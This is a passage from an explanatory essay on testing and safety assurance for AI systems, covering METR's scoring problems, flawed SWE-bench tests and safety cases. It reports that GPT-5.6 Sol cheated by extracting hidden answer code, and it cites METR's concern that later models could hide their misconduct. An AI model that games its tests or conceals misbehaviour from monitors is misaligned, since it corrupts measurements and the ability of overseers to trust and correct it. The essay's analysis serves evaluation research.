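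ISO 21448 sorts the situations a car might meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Tests against requirements are suited to known hazards. To find unknown ones, developers have to explore, for instance by driving the car in many kinds of traffic and weather, though no amount of exploring can show that none are left.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a 2022 paper by Raji and colleagues, includes missing safety features in its taxonomy of AI failures, which the interim International Scientific Report reproduced. The category is mainly meant for failures that engineers can anticipate but can't completely prevent. One example is a Nest smoke alarm that people could silence by waving at it. Other movements could silence it by accident, and the alarm had no safeguard against this. Nest's own laboratory tests revealed the problem, but only after the company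 had sold the alarm to the public. The missing rule fits the category less well, since nobody had anticipated the loss of a sole copy.

### One model, three scores

Tests of AI models also need a specification, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same set of attempts.

METR was measuring the model's *50 per cent time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. A model usually succeeds less often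 as tasks get longer, so METR can estimate the length at which the model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Testers can reasonably score this kind of specification gaming in more than one way.

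A hypothetical example shows why the scoring matters so much. A model makes ten attempts at a 12-hour task. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. The table shows its success rate alongside METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the tester scores cheating | Imaginary model at 12 hours | Estimated horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
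| As failure | 4 out of 10, or 40% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 4 out of 7, or 57% | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 7 out of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If cheating counts as failure, the imaginary model falls short of 50 per cent at 12 hours, so its horizon is shorter than 12 hours. Under either of the other rules, its horizon is longer. The choice of rule had a much larger effect on the real estimate because there was little other evidence about long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

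METR normally scores cheating as failure, and Transformer notes that the resulting 11.3 hours is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do within the rules, but it may underestimate the model, which might have been able to complete some tasks without cheating. Scoring cheating as success measures how good the model is at getting a pass by any route, rather than its skill at the task. That broader ability might also matter to somebody who worries about AI agents breaking out of test environments.

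METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming problems, often had flawed rules, unlike METR's evaluation, where the problem was that the model broke them. Each problem in the set comes from a real open-source project. A model gets the code from before the fix and a description of what needs fixing, and it succeeds if its new code passes tests it hasn't seen.

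OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs of each. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI says in one place that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests, and elsewhere on the page that this share had material issues in the tests, the description or both.

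The most common flaw was overly strict tests. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The percentage works out to 82 problems, about 16 per cent of the whole set. A programmer who solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so much of the gap between that and 100 may have been unrelated to the models' ability.

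Some passes were suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It passed one of them because it remembered a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't specify. Its written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's later release notes.

The published examples are convincing and anyone can check them, which matters because OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the tests when its models fail them. The more serious limitation is that the audit started from problems that a model had trouble solving. This let it find many tests that reject good code, but made it poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad code. The missing rule variant has a test that accepts bad code, which is usually the greater safety risk.

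OpenAI later checked for both in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. In 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the main problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. A review by AI agents put the share at 4.1 per cent, which suggests that it isn't easy to see what a test has left out. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

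### Thirty thousand clean runs

Repeating a test helps a tester find rare failures, but it may not make up for a poor test. Suppose an agent destroys an irreplaceable record in one run out of 10,000, and the tester counts this as a failure. If she runs it 10,000 times, she still has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 30,000 runs, the chance drops to 5 per cent.

If a system completes a large number of independent runs without failing, three divided by that number is an upper limit on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. After 30,000 such runs, the limit is one in 10,000.

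The limit holds only for conditions like those in the test. If the tester used copies of the same five disks every time, it may not hold for other disks. It also applies only to what she counts as a failure. In the missing rule variant, the agent could delete the only copy of a contract in all 30,000 runs and pass every time. More runs would only give a more precise estimate of how often the agent frees up space.

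In its audit, OpenAI ran o3 64 times on each problem, which was enough to show that the model's difficulties weren't just bad luck. But the runs couldn't show whether those difficulties came from the model or from flaws in the problems, so OpenAI needed engineers to read the tests.

A test can also miss harm by dividing behaviour into pieces that are too small. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that developers often check a chatbot's answers one at a time. A child could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot over several weeks without any single answer breaking a rule. Testing more answers individually wouldn't reveal this, because the harm comes from the conversation as a whole.

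Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children and identified a main cause for each. They attributed 779 to how people and organisations had deployed or governed the system, 297 to misuse and only 196 to the model's behaviour or a technical fault. They treat these figures as provisional because the coders agreed only moderately about causes. Testing models may also prevent incidents that would never appear in these figures, because developers can fix the faults they find before release.

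### When can the search for hazards stop?

A conformance test has the practical advantage of ending once the tester has covered every requirement. A search for hazards that nobody has written down has no such end point, for much the same reason that nobody can list everything a camera shouldn't do. The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant produced 436 actions and still missed the one about the valve, so a developer could fairly ask how many would have been enough.

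Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries address this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer has to state her claims, reasons and assumptions so that others can challenge them, but she doesn't have to show that no hazard remains. The search for hazards can stop when the argument is strong enough for what is at stake. A program that sorts holiday photographs can rely on a much weaker argument than one that controls a reactor.

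A good safety case can also cover hazards that nobody has thought of. Suppose the storage agent moves files to a cheap archive, where they stay for 30 days before being deleted. The developer can now argue that the company will be able to recover any file the agent shouldn't have removed, without listing every reason the agent might remove one. The missing rule would have done little damage under this design.

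The argument depends on the assumption that somebody will notice the loss within 30 days. This is a poor assumption because the agent picks files that nobody has opened for a long time. The company might not look for an old contract until a dispute arises three years later. But a reviewer can see the assumption and object to it, which she could not do if she had only a list of passed tests. The developer could then lengthen the period or add a check for other copies.

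Leveson is sceptical about assurance done at the end of a project. By then a serious problem is so expensive to fix that everyone would prefer not to find one, and the work can become a formality. She cites the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry found that the people responsible for assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features in its design. This is a strong objection to writing a safety case after everything else is finished, and a good reason to have someone with no stake in its success challenge it. The objection has less force when developers start the safety case early, while changing the design is still cheap.

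Assumptions also need checking after release. At Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, scientists had shown that a catalyst didn't react with a chemical used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. In 2014 the two reacted, and a reactor exploded. Leveson recommends that companies record the assumptions behind a design and watch for signs that they no longer hold. For the storage agent, that could mean raising an alarm when somebody turns off the nightly backups, since many files would then have no second copy.

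Such signs are harder to spot when the system can affect what observers see. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to detect, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. In its view, a clean record means little unless outsiders can also check how the developer obtained it, and they can't do that in an ordinary pre-release test because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.
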